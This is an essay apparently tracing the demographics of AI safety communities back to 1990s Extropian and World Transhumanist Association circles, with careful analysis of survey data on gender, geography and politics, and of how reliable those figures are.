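# The demographic makeup of AI safety and its roots in 1990s transhumanism

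## The communities involved and how their membership is measured

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments, universities and large companies now fund it. In the 1990s hardly anyone did such work, and the few people who worried about machines smarter than their makers mostly knew one another through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. These transhumanist circles were small, and most of their members were men who wrote in English and had technical training. Many were libertarians, and many of the most active members lived in California.

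That beginning raises two questions. The first is whether the profile persisted as concern about AI passed from one community to the next over more than thirty years. The second is whether a narrow membership led the field to overlook problems or arguments that other people would have noticed. To answer either, we need to know who these communities were and be fairly skeptical of the percentages that circulate about them.

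### From the Extropians to the AI safety field

Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the wish to exceed human limits back through Renaissance humanism and alchemy to the myth of Icarus. Organized transhumanism, with a mailing list whose members can be counted, is much more recent. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to the University of Southern California, and a fellow graduate student, T.O. Morrow, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The Extropians, as members of this movement were called, combined optimism about technology with radical libertarian politics. These dates come from *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002). James Hughes is himself a transhumanist, but he wanted a democratic version of the movement and disliked the Extropians' politics, so his descriptions of them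 call for more caution than his dates. By his account, most Extropians had never met another one, and their community existed on the email list.

In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had taken part in Extropian discussions, organised the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) for people of varied political views who shared the Extropians' hopes for technology. It later took the name Humanity+. The two groups overlapped from the start. Max More contributed to the WTA's founding documents, and the Extropy Institute affiliated with the WTA after a tense first reception.

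Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant in the Extropian list, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. It was the first organisation devoted to the risks of superhuman AI. The original name refers to the singularity, a predicted break in history after which machines far more intelligent than people set the pace of change. In a later survey of the movement, Hughes treats the people who expected the singularity as a separate current, alongside the Extropians and the WTA. The institute had staff and donors but, unlike the WTA, no members, so its following is harder to count.

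LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about clear thinking, opened in 2009. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* names Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, also a former Extropian, as two founders of the community around the site. It notes that both publicly advocate cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics was a standard transhumanist interest. The rationalist community consists of the readers of LessWrong and related blogs, such as Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, together with their local meetup groups.

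Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It took shape around 2011, largely among Oxford philosophers and students whose main concern was global poverty, and later came to overlap with the rationalist community. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents identified as effective altruists and another 35% chose "sorta". EA also became a major source of money and staff for AI safety.

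The present AI safety field is larger and looser than any of these. It includes researchers at AI companies, academics, policy staff and trainees in several fellowship programmes. Some spent years on LessWrong, while others came from machine learning and have never heard of the Extropians. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024), the company AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) separately. About 375 people responded across the two surveys.

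A handful of individuals connect the communities directly. Otherwise, the communities are linked through readership and recruitment. A trait found in both 1990s transhumanism and AI safety could have passed from one community to the next, or could have entered each one independently.

### The five traits

The profile consists of sex or gender, language and country, city, occupation, and politics. These traits can change independently, so the profile should not be treated as a single type that either survived or died out. In 2012 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, summarised a survey by the Terasem Movement and found transhumanists alike in nearly every respect except politics. They were mostly white, male, urban, educated and unreligious, but no political group had an overwhelming majority. Anyone who took libertarianism alone as the marker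 of the old profile would have concluded that it was breaking up, even though transhumanists were still mostly male.

Some of the five traits are also easier to measure than others. Nearly every questionnaire covers sex and country. City is harder, because organisers seldom ask for it and because a group can have a core in California while most of its members live elsewhere. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 82.5% of respondents said they had never been to the in-person community in California, and only 27 of 475 had spent years there. Those 27 may well include many of the people who run the community. For city, the places where groups hold conferences, rent offices and hire staff are therefore better evidence than any percentage of readers.

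A high share of programmers is a meaningful finding about a website's readers, but it is nearly true by definition for AI safety researchers, since they study AI for a living. For them, it is more informative to ask what they trained in before. Data on language are skewed because a questionnaire in English, announced on English-language sites, will mostly reach people who read English.

### Who counts as a member

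Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, tried to combine two ways of defining a belief system: by its doctrine and by what the people who claim it believe in practice. From WTA member surveys he picked the ten statements that drew the most agreement, such as that people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities (95% agreed), and proposed that anyone who accepts half of them is probably a transhumanist. Of the transhumanists who responded, 96% pass this test. But Hughes built it from existing members' answers, so the high score is unsurprising, and many people who have never heard of the WTA would presumably pass too.

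In practice, the communities count anyone who signs up or answers a survey. In 2002 the WTA had 1,500 "basic members" (people who had signed up). The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited everyone who identified as a "LessWronger", including people who only read the site, people who barely visited it but followed related blogs, and fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Effective altruism has no agreed test of membership either, and the people who run its survey acknowledge that nobody knows the movement's true composition.

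These communities have no membership lists from which to draw a random sample, so nearly all the figures on them come from self-selected surveys, which anyone who sees the link can choose to answer. How well the percentages describe the whole community depends on who responds, which is rarely random. The EA organisers suspect that less involved people skip their survey. Long surveys also deter people who are short of time, and the median respondent took 40 minutes to complete the 2016 LessWrong census.

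The WTA is a partial exception. It knew where its members lived, and Hughes could report that the 1,100 or more responses to its 2004 and 2005 surveys roughly matched a membership that was 45% American. Such checks are rare in this literature, and this one covers only country. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, cites the WTA's third member survey as finding that 90% of respondents were male, but there was no similar check for gender, and men may have been more or less willing than women to respond.

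### What can move a percentage

These effects are easiest to see in the LessWrong census because it has run for so long and its organisers publish their counts. According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, the index page of the series, Scott Alexander started it and other volunteers later took it over. The new organisers changed its methods.

The census asks about sex at birth and gender in separate questions, and the two give different shares of women. *2022 survey results* reports that 11.5% of respondents were female by birth and 13.1% were cisgender or transgender women. A year later the figures were 10.7% and 15.5%, so the share of women fell slightly by the first measure and rose by the second, even though the same people answered both questions. Both measures are valid, but a series that switches between them partway through will show a false trend.

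Political views are even harder to measure. LessWrong respondents choose one label from a list, so a person with libertarian views on markets and liberal views on everything else can report only one of the two. "Liberal" also means different things in the United States and Germany. The EA survey uses a left-to-right scale with "libertarian" as a separate option, so a "social democrat" and a "liberal" on LessWrong might both tick "centre-left" there. Results also vary by question within a single census. In 2022, "libertarian" was the most popular label on LessWrong, at 33.9%, but on a separate question about American parties, 36 people chose the Democrats and two chose the Republicans.

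By 2023 the libertarian share had dropped to 25.2% and "liberal" led. The shift more likely came from a change in who answered than from an error in the 2022 form, which was the organiser's explanation. The organiser had regretted not announcing the 2022 census on other sites and advertised the next one widely. Responses tripled from 186 to 558, and one respondent in six now came through Discord, a chat service. The 2022 form had mistakenly let people write in their own answer under "other", which the organiser thought might have drawn votes away from "liberal". But only ten people fell under "other", and if all ten had ticked "liberal" instead, libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55.

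These figures are also subject to sampling error. For a random sample of n people in which a share p has some trait, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 183 answers and 11.5% women, the margin is about 4.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 7% or as high as 16%. *2014 Survey Results*, with 1,503 respondents and 11.9% women, has a margin of under two points. The share of libertarians fell by 8.7 points between 2022 and 2023, and the margin for that difference is about 8, so the fall is barely distinguishable from chance, even before considering the effect of advertising. The formula also assumes random sampling, which none of these surveys used, so their real uncertainty is larger by an amount that nobody can calculate.

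When fewer people answer a survey, the mix of respondents can also change. Responses to the LessWrong census halved between 2023 and 2024, from 558 to 279. First-time respondents fell from 349 to 119, while repeat respondents fell only from 166 to 140. Repeat respondents therefore rose from under a third of those who answered the question to more than half. That alone would shift the results for any trait on which the two groups differ, even if nobody had joined, left or changed their mind. It is safer to compare cohorts, meaning people who joined in the same period, or the same individuals' answers in two different years, but few surveys allow this. Even in the EA survey, which tries to follow people, roughly three quarters of the 2022 respondents could not be matched to an answer in 2024.

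Percentages also depend on how blank answers are counted. The 2016 LessWrong census had 3,083 respondents by the organisers' count and 2,565 by that of the Brain Preservation Foundation, probably because many people abandoned the form partway. Asked their sex at birth, 2,021 people answered male and 393 female. The men are 66% of the 3,083 people who opened the form but 84% of those who answered the question. The gap is larger in the 2022 census, where 74 of the 104 people who answered the item on effective altruism said they belonged to it. They are 71.2% of those who answered but only 40% of all respondents.

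### Turning ratios into shares

Writers on these communities often give the ratio of men to women instead of the percentage of women. If there are r men for every woman, the share of women is 1/(1 + r), so a ratio of 9 to 1 means 10% women, and 4 to 1 means 20%. Conversely, if the share of women is s, there are (1 − s)/s men for every woman.

The formula counts only men and women. For the 2014 LessWrong census, with 1,311 men and 179 women, it gives a share of women of 12.0%, close to the published 11.9% because few people left the question blank. In the 2024 EA survey, about 5% of respondents were non-binary or described their gender in another way, so the formula gives 27.7%, compared with the published 26.3%.

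Ratios also distort change. When the ratio of men to women falls from 9:1 to 8:1, women's share rises by about one percentage point, but when it falls from 3:1 to 2:1, their share rises by more than eight.

Mistaking the ratio of women to men for women's share of a group can lead to wrong conclusions, as it did with the 2016 LessWrong census. The organisers recruited well beyond the site itself, among former readers who had moved to other blogs and forums, and the share of respondents who were female by birth rose to 16%, from 12% two years before. To test whether the wider recruitment had caused the rise, a volunteer picked out the people still active on the site or at its meetups, 425 men and 66 women. The volunteer divided 66 by 425, got 15.5%, and dropped the idea because the figure was so close to the overall one. The correct share is 66 out of 491, or 13.4%. Among everyone else it was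 17%, so the wider recruitment probably did account for a good part of the increase.

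## The Extropians, 1988 to 2002

Max More and T.O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. They had coined the title to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The magazine covered life extension, space travel, machine intelligence and "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a computer. *The Extropian Creed* (2000), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Goertzel had argued with Extropians on their email list and been close to one of them, so his essay has some value as testimony, though he was hostile to their politics.

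The organised membership was much smaller. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a profile of the group in the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported that the Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members and that another 500 people followed the email list. More admitted that the Institute was barely getting by. McClellan described its following as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American. Some had come through cryonics. After a car crash, Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science-fiction films, had signed up to be frozen, which led her to the Extropians.

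### Los Angeles, Silicon Valley and everywhere else

The Extropian movement began in Los Angeles. The Extropians held most of their conferences in the Bay Area, but about two thirds of the Institute's members lived outside California.

The founders' university was there, and in 1995 the Institute's office was a room upstairs in More's flat in Marina del Rey. The meeting McClellan attended was in another flat a few miles away, in Culver City. The centre of activity then moved north. By 1998 the Institute had a postal address in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley. *Extro Conferences*, the Institute's own record, lists five conferences between 1994 and 2001. Four were in the Bay Area, with one in Sunnyvale, one in Berkeley and two in San Jose. The 1995 conference was in Santa Monica, on the edge of Los Angeles.

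Extropians in Northern California already had a busy social scene by the first conference. On the eve of the conference, Whitaker (1994) invited Extropians and cypherpunks (campaigners for strong encryption as a defence against governments) to a house in Cupertino called the Nexus, in *(Fwd) PARTY*. Whitaker also sent the invitation to a separate email list for Bay Area Extropians. Romana Machado, who fixed bugs in Apple's Newton handheld computer, shared a similar house in Sunnyvale, the Exclave, with two other Extropians.

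The best evidence on where members lived comes from the Institute's own database. In December 2001 E. Shaun Russell, the Institute's operations officer, looked up everyone who had been a member in the previous two years. He reported in *Re: Local Groups Wanted!* (Russell, 2001) that 32% lived in California, north and south combined. Texas had 7.7%, Washington and Oregon 5.6%, the New York area 5.5% and greater Washington, D.C. 4.1%. Canada had 5%, England 2.5% and Germany 1.8%, with 3.6% in the rest of the world. All the American regions in his figures add up to 87%, so California had more than a third of the American members, about three times its share of the country's population. The Bay Area alone must have had less than a third of all members.

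These were people who paid dues to an American organisation, which probably inflates the American share. Russell warned that many Extropians never joined, and said there were "a lot" of them in Sweden and Australia. Hughes lists local groups that met in person only in California, Washington and Boston, but the 1999 conference programme also includes a contribution from "the Textropians".

The best-known participants came from a wider range of countries than the membership did. Max More grew up in Bristol and studied at Oxford, where he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics company Alcor. Anders Sandberg founded the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph and spoke at the 1997, 1999 and 2001 conferences. Nick Bostrom appeared on a panel in 1999 for the World Transhumanist Association, and More thanked him for comments on the movement's statement of principles. Sasha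 Chislenko, who worked on software that recommends products based on other users' ratings, had fled the Soviet Union. The Australian novelist Damien Broderick posted to the email list for most of its existence. All of them wrote in English, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Broderick went to California mainly for conferences.

### The poll of 2002

Usable numbers survive from only one early poll of the Extropians, taken in February and March 2002 and reported in the text and footnotes of Hughes (2002), *The Politics of Transhumanism*. More than 80% of respondents were male, and 58% were between 16 and 30 years old. Most had done some postgraduate study. Thirty percent earned less than $10,000 a year, another 30% earned between $10,000 and $50,000, and 24% earned $100,000 or more. Hughes assumed that many of the poorest were students, which fits the respondents' ages.

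On politics, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". Another 18% placed themselves on the American liberal left, 5% were conservatives or moderates, 7% were apolitical and 15% chose "other". Hughes says that those who chose "other" mostly favoured a minimal state, which would bring the anti-statist share to up to 71%. Because this is his own interpretation of their answers, 56% is the safer figure.

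Hughes does not say how many people answered. The usual margin of error on 56% would be about 14 percentage points with 50 respondents and about 7 with 200, and either is too wide to establish that libertarians were a majority. The poll was also self-selected, so regular posters with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part than the many subscribers who only read.

The poll is only indirect evidence about the 1990s. More than half the respondents were 30 or younger in early 2002, which means they were at most about 16 when *Extropy* first appeared and 19 when the email list opened, so most of them could have had little to do with the founding years. The libertarian share may have been higher earlier. In 2000 Goertzel called the vast majority of Extropians radical libertarians, and Hughes says that more non-libertarians began to speak up on the list in the late 1990s. But during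 the same years some people who disliked the Extropians' politics moved to the World Transhumanist Association, which would have left the remaining group more libertarian. Without an earlier poll, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

On average, Extropian respondents expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017, though 21% expected no single event of that kind. Most of those who did expect one thought it would come from computing or AI, from medicine, or from nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules).

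### How many women took part

In February 2001 a man in Montreal wrote to the email list that he was tired of being the only Extropian he knew, and asked whether any women shared his interests. His message set off the most detailed surviving discussion of the group's sex ratio. Chris Rasch told him that the odds were poor because the Institute recruited from three mostly male populations: computing professionals, scientists and libertarians (Rasch 2001, *Re: anybody out there?*). Rasch guessed that women made up less than 10% of members, while Amara Graps, an American astronomer working in Germany, guessed 20–30%. Russell then checked the records and found the figure was 12.6%.

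This agrees with the poll taken a year later. If more than 80% of respondents were male and, as Hughes reports, 8% chose "other" as their gender, women were at most about 12%. The "other" option included "changing" and "complicated". It is hard to know how many people chose it to describe their lives and how many because they looked forward to choosing their bodies. One Extropian told McClellan that after uploading he would want several bodies, at least one of them female.

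Russell thought the membership figure reflected who was willing or able to pay, and that Graps's estimate was closer for Extropians in general. He also remembered women as roughly a third of both the audience and the speakers at past conferences. Graps (2001), in *re: anybody out there?*, remembered the same proportion at three conferences, and added that she was not a paying member herself. Rasch suspected that many of the women had come to indulge a partner's eccentric interests. Graps replied that they were not primarily partners or spouses. Rasch then conceded that many of the women he met at the only Extropian conference he had attended did have a strong interest of their own, although many others seemed to have come because of a partner.

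Nobody recorded who was in the audiences, but the Institute's conference pages list the speakers. The table counts each speaker once per conference, with sex inferred from names.

| Year | Speakers and panellists | Women | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| 1995 | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| 1997 | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| 1999 | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| 2001 | 22 | 2 | 9% |

Women were 14 of the 78 speakers (18%) at the four conferences held before the exchange. Russell's memory of a third was too high for the speakers, and the shared memory of the audience may also be too high. But the programmes support Graps's broader point that women took more part in the movement than its membership rolls suggest.

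The most prominent woman was Natasha Vita-More, an artist formerly known as Nancie Clark, who married Max More. She spoke at every conference after the first, launched the movement's political action group in 2001 and was president of the Institute by 2004. According to Hughes, she won a local office in Los Angeles in 1992 on the Green Party ticket, with transhumanism as her platform, and resigned halfway through her term because she found the Greens too left-wing. Machado gave a talk at the 1994 conference on five ways to fight entropy in daily life, and released a free program for hiding messages inside other data. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, spoke in 1997 and 1999. Vita-More and Sharon Presley sat on a panel about the future of gender in 1997.

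### Why women left the lists

Rasch attributed the gender imbalance to recruitment, since a group that draws on programmers and libertarians will be mostly male whatever its members do. Others on the lists thought the members' behaviour was also to blame. Hughes writes that some women left the Extropian list over its "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation", but he doesn't name them or say how many left.

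In February 1998 members were joking about the need to clone some female Extropians. One of them asked what the shortage of women showed about Extropians, and den Otter (1998), in *Re: Where are the Women?*, asked in return what it showed about everyone else. Kathryn Aegis, who later helped write the founding documents of the World Transhumanist Association, replied that it was the thirtieth time she had heard the question (Aegis, 1998, *Re: Where are the Women?*). By her account, when she became the first woman to post to a separate Transhumanist list, at least fifteen men told her that she was unwelcome, and two asked the list's owner to remove her. The owner refused, and he, Sandberg and many other men took her side in an argument that lasted about two weeks.

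That episode did not take place on the Extropian list, and the hostile men met considerable opposition. The rest of her message is more relevant to the Extropians. She wrote that over two years, many women who had silently read both lists and then left had sent her notes about it. Most mentioned misogyny, and some had received crude sexual advances or felt that men treated them as stupid. Women who left for more mundane reasons had less cause to write to her, so the notes cannot show how common such treatment was. But they are evidence that the lists lost women who were interested enough in the ideas to subscribe, and recruitment from male professions cannot explain that loss.

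A dispute over a packet from the Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is harder to judge, because both accounts rely on memory. Henn (2001), in *Re: What can we do?*, recalled that the packet had described women and underrepresented minorities as, with rare exceptions, less intelligent and less motivated than white and Asian men. Another student, quoted by Scott (2001) in *Extropian Lies*, had received the packet as a freshman and remembered it as an attack on affirmative action that was neither racist nor sexist.

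### What the members had in common

Robin Hanson had wanted better data for years. In July 1996, More posted the latest version of the Extropian Principles and said that they expressed attitudes Extropians held in common. In *The Extropian Principles*, Hanson (1996) asked whether that was true. He suspected that members mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future. He proposed giving Extropians and a comparison group of outsiders a questionnaire about the attitudes in the Principles, personality type, birth order and other traits, and using statistical analysis to find which of these best predicted who called themselves an Extropian.

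More was unenthusiastic. He doubted that technical understanding would set future Extropians apart from other people, and he preferred to make the movement appeal to more personality types. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Extropian Principles* that he saw no reason to promote an official idea if most members turned out not to care for it. When More asked whether Hanson was offering to run the survey, Hanson said not by himself, and not yet.

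It was a good design because a comparison group can separate the traits of Extropians from those of technical people in general, which a survey of members alone, such as the 2002 poll, cannot do. Rasch suggested a simpler version in 2001, a one-page anonymous form for people to fill in at the door of the next conference. List members drafted questions on age, profession, gender and residence, and Rasch added income, religion, ethnicity and charitable giving. No results from either proposal seem to have survived.

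Technical training did not make everyone feel at home on the list. In November 2001 a subscriber who signed as Dave wrote that he had worked with computers since 1978, as a professor and then in industry, and had joined to learn about Extropians. After a few months he considered most of them "techno-religious ideologues" and was deleting nine tenths of the messages.

### Libertarianism in the Extropian Principles

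The Principles, the movement's official creed, included a theory of markets for most of the 1990s. The first issue of *Extropy* had already listed libertarian politics among its subjects. In 1991 the magazine devoted much of an issue to the idea that order can arise without anyone in charge. The issue included an essay by Morrow on privately produced law, which drew on anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms in a free market should take over even the courts and the police.

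Version 2.6 of the Principles, from 1995, set this out under the heading "Spontaneous Order". The term covers any order that nobody designed, and More's examples included ecosystems, biological evolution and the brain. His argument about society came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is spread across millions of people, so no group of experts can gather it. Market prices pass it on, since each price reflects what many buyers and sellers know. More concluded that central planners will always do worse than free exchange and that society should rely on voluntary institutions. He went further than Hayek by listing democracy, along with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, among the systems humanity was leaving behind.

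Some members objected. In 1996 Goertzel asked on the list what libertarianism had to do with futuristic technology, and argued that free markets tend toward monopoly, as software had under Microsoft. More (1996) left the question about technology for others to answer. On monopoly, he replied in *Re: The Extropian Principles* that Microsoft still faced tough competition, and asked whether software would improve if government committees decided who could make it and at what price.

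The list archives show that the softening of the Principles came before 2000, the date Hughes gives, and had causes besides the two he links it to, outside criticism and More's growing maturity. In August 1996 More told the list that he had been thinking of dropping Spontaneous Order for "well over a year". His reasons then were practical: most people did not understand the term, and it could suggest that Extropians approved of every undesigned order, whatever it produced. He planned to replace it with a principle of "Self-Ownership", which still included free markets, under the heading "Voluntary Relationships", in a message he sent that September.

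The political change came in 1998. A draft of version 3.0 went to the list that September, and one member, who supported capitalism, complained that it endorsed capitalism more strongly than the old text. Another participant argued that markets were a technology like any other, so someone who preferred to allocate resources without money could still be an Extropian. More first replied that markets were not just another technology, but by October he had changed his mind. He wrote that a moneyless system would be compatible with the Principles if anyone could make it work, and that he was dropping "any talk of markets as fundamental". On 21 October, More (1998) announced a near-final text in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, with "Open Society" replacing "Spontaneous Order".

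The finished version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), also makes small changes in this direction. It replaces "market-mediated" environmentalism with "non-coercive" environmentalism, and credits "an effective economic system", rather than the market price system, with encouraging conservation. It drops democracy from a list of things to outgrow, and now says that Extropians can pursue their goals in many kinds of society, though not under theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian rule.

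Much of the old politics remained. The new text expresses scepticism of "coercive political solutions", and its list of ten essential books includes Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's anarcho-capitalist *The Machinery of Freedom*. The 2002 poll suggests that members did not become moderates when the creed changed. More had doubted Spontaneous Order since at least 1995, so his doubts cannot have begun as a response to the World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1997. The debate over the draft shows that Extropians who liked markets also helped remove them from the creed.

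### The critics and More's replies

Journalists and cultural critics noticed the Extropians after *Wired* magazine profiled them in 1994. Two years later the *Wired* writer Paulina Borsook debated More on the magazine's website and accused the movement of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She developed this criticism into *Cyberselfish*, a book on the technology industry's libertarianism. In *Escape Velocity* the critic Mark Dery described the Extropians and similar groups as "body-loathing" and wanting to escape their own flesh.

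Dery also drew a damaging statement from Hans Moravec, a roboticist and prominent Extropian who would give the keynote at the first conference. In 1993 Dery asked him what intelligent robots would mean for society. Moravec said the social consequences were largely irrelevant, because robots would leave people behind "like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery refused to compare poor people with failed species of reptile, Moravec said he would make the comparison himself. Goertzel, who reports the exchange, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. But he felt the exchange exposed a gap in Extropian thinking, since the movement's writers claimed that wealth from new technology would reach everyone but spent very little time on how.

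McClellan put similar objections to More in 1995. More denied that Extropians were elitists, said anyone could join and predicted that the benefits would trickle down from the rich in the long run. In reply to the charge of hating the body, he said he liked his own a great deal, and that people who uploaded their minds would still want bodies, only with something more effective than a brain inside. This answers Dery's charge fairly directly, but the reply about elitism depends on an economic forecast that someone who doubts trickle-down economics has no reason to accept. The 1998 Principles gave a fuller answer to the charge of selfishness, with passages on benevolence and respect for other people's choices. They also dismissed freedom without responsibility as "an adolescent's demand for license". Hughes took this as a real departure from Rand's ethics of self-interest.

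Hughes's own criticism was partly about strategy. In his view, the Extropians defended liberty but neglected equality and solidarity, the other two ideals of the Enlightenment, so they had little to offer a public worried about whether new technologies would be safe or affordable. He thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because it would arrive without collective effort. After presenting a first draft of the paper, Hughes helped reorganise the World Transhumanist Association and became its secretary. Some Extropians suspected him of trying to use the association to advance left-wing politics.

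He observed that when list members raised the possibility that a new technology might cause a catastrophe, others usually dismissed it as easy to fix or as a risk worth taking. Eliezer Yudkowsky was by then paying more attention to such risks. He was also a libertarian, and told Goertzel that this was partly because adults who tried to help him as a child had done harm. At the 2001 conference in San Jose, which his Singularity Institute helped sponsor, he and Sandberg sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence".

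## Wider transhumanism and the Singularity Institute, 1998 to 2009

European transhumanists had read the same email list as the Californians, but anarcho-capitalism appealed to them much less. Anders Sandberg wrote in 1994 that transhumanist ideas would combine with many kinds of politics, and that the libertarian version dominated the internet because the Extropians were better organised than anyone else. Max Rasmussen, who reviewed a 1999 conference of European transhumanists, was pleased that the first speaker was a "bleeding heart humanist socialist". He thought such variety made the discussion more refined than it usually was on the Extropian list. Hughes quotes both men to explain why the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was formed. Nick Bostrom also had an academic motive. He wanted universities to take transhumanism seriously as a field of study, and the WTA soon had its own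 journal.

The contrast between tolerant Europeans and doctrinaire Americans suited Hughes, but he did accept corrections from the other side. In January 2002 he told the Extropian list that comments from Max More and Natasha Vita-More had helped him fix a couple of errors. Someone on the list still objected, in a long reply, that the paper made the Extropy Institute's history look like the history of transhumanism as a whole. The same person thought one could just as well trace the movement to technocratic communism.

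### The Declaration and the FAQ

Several dozen Americans and Europeans worked on the WTA's two founding documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and a long FAQ. According to Hughes, the most influential contributors were Bostrom, Sandberg, Kathryn Aegis and David Pearce, a British utilitarian.

The Declaration defends the right to use technology on oneself, as the Extropian Principles did. It also warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could wipe out intelligent life, and calls for public forums and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. It commits transhumanists to the well-being of all sentient creatures, including any artificial ones, and endorses no party or platform.

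The FAQ also addresses whether new technologies will benefit only the rich. It begins with the same trickle-down forecast that More had given *The Observer*, but concedes that a treatment to raise intelligence might at first be so expensive that it would widen the gap between rich and poor. It says a society that finds this unacceptable should redistribute more wealth through taxes and free services, and could even cover genetic enhancement under social security. This falls well short of socialism, since the FAQ leaves each society to decide how much inequality to accept, but no version of the Extropian Principles had proposed taxation as a remedy for any problem.

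The two groups' documents differed less than Hughes suggests, because More was removing the theory of markets from the Principles in the same year that the WTA drafted its Declaration. In 2000 Hughes exposed a neo-Nazi site that had joined a ring of linked transhumanist websites, and in February 2002 the WTA set a limit on its tolerance by voting that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism.

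### What the member surveys found

The WTA surveyed its members three times. Hughes has given both 2003 and 2004 as the year of the first survey. The second followed in 2005 and the third in 2007, when the association had about 5,000 members.

Americans made up 45% of the WTA's membership, compared with 87% of the Extropy Institute's recent members. The Institute counted only people who paid dues, which explains part of the gap, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

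English remained the working language. When the WTA, by then calling itself Humanity+, advertised for an executive director, candidates could live anywhere but had to be fluent in English, with other languages "a plus", according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Job Opening* (2008).

Politics changed even more. Hughes reports that across the three surveys, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians combined by two to one. In the 2002 Extropian poll, libertarians and anarchists alone had outnumbered the left by three to one. Hughes ran the WTA surveys and was on the left himself, and one of the labels respondents could choose in 2007 was "technoprogressive", the name his faction used, which 16% chose. The two-to-one ratio also leaves out moderates and people with no politics, so the left may not have been a majority.

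In the 2005 survey results that Hughes published, 83% of members supported a woman's right to end a pregnancy, 80% thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years, and 78% would consider uploading their minds if that were the only way to go on existing. Sixty-two percent were secular and 24% were religious or spiritual in some sense.

Only a minority expected anything like a singularity. Reynolds noted with some alarm that almost a third of respondents to the third survey predicted that new technologies would cause abrupt, cataclysmic change worldwide by 2040. Just 46% believed that humans and their enhanced successors could live together in one society.

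The same survey found that 90% of respondents were men. The WTA had recruited worldwide and across the political spectrum, and a feminist had helped write its founding documents, but the share of men among its respondents was at least as high as it had been among the Extropians.

### The Terasem survey as a check

In July 2012 the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, paid for an online poll of 49 questions, which drew 818 responses in nine days. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported that 90.1% of respondents were male and that 85.4% were white, 10% were of multiple races, 3.3% were Asian and 1% were Black. The poll would be weak evidence on its own, since it is a single survey paid for by an interested party.

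Of the respondents, 32.7% called themselves liberal, 16.9% socialist and 4.2% Marxist. These groups total 53.8%, compared with 27.4% who were libertarian, which is almost exactly the ratio Hughes had reported. Another 15.6% were moderates, leaving only about 3% for conservatives and others. The left's lead was smaller if some of the Europeans took "liberal" to mean a believer in free markets.

The two surveys drew on overlapping groups of people. Pellissier advertised the poll through the IEET, the think tank Hughes and Bostrom founded in 2005, and through the social media accounts of David Orban and Alex Lightman, who had both been active in Humanity+. But the poll also reached people with little connection to the old WTA. In a second essay, *My Favorite H+ Philosophers*, Pellissier (2012) lamented that 58.1% of respondents did not know who David Pearce was, though Pearce had co-founded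 the WTA.

That essay also reports that 37.9% of respondents were in mathematics, science or computing, which lets us test whether transhumanism was mostly male because technical work is. Women were 9.9% of all respondents, so even if none of them worked in those fields, at least 84% of the respondents in other occupations were men (9.9 divided by 62.1 is 16%). Some were probably students heading for technical careers, since 55% of respondents were under 30. But 13% of respondents worked in arts, design, entertainment or sport and 9% in education, and a group that drew equally on men and women in such fields would have had far more women.

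Women were more visible near the top, as they had been at the Extropian conferences. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) contains statements by ten candidates, three of them women: Vita-More, the writer Kristi Scott and Amy Li, a designer born in China. Li said that many transhumanists came from science or research but she did not. Other candidates lived in New Zealand and India, and one divided his year between Seattle, Russia and China. A small board can easily be more varied than its electorate, so the list is poor evidence about ordinary members.

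### The Singularity Institute and SL4

The organisation that led to today's AI safety field developed alongside the WTA, but on different mailing lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky published "The Singularitarian Principles" on 1 January 2000. In February he and others began writing on a new list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how startling a future a person could calmly discuss. In May he rushed out a design for an AI in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives these dates and also records that he used the Extropian list to announce early work.

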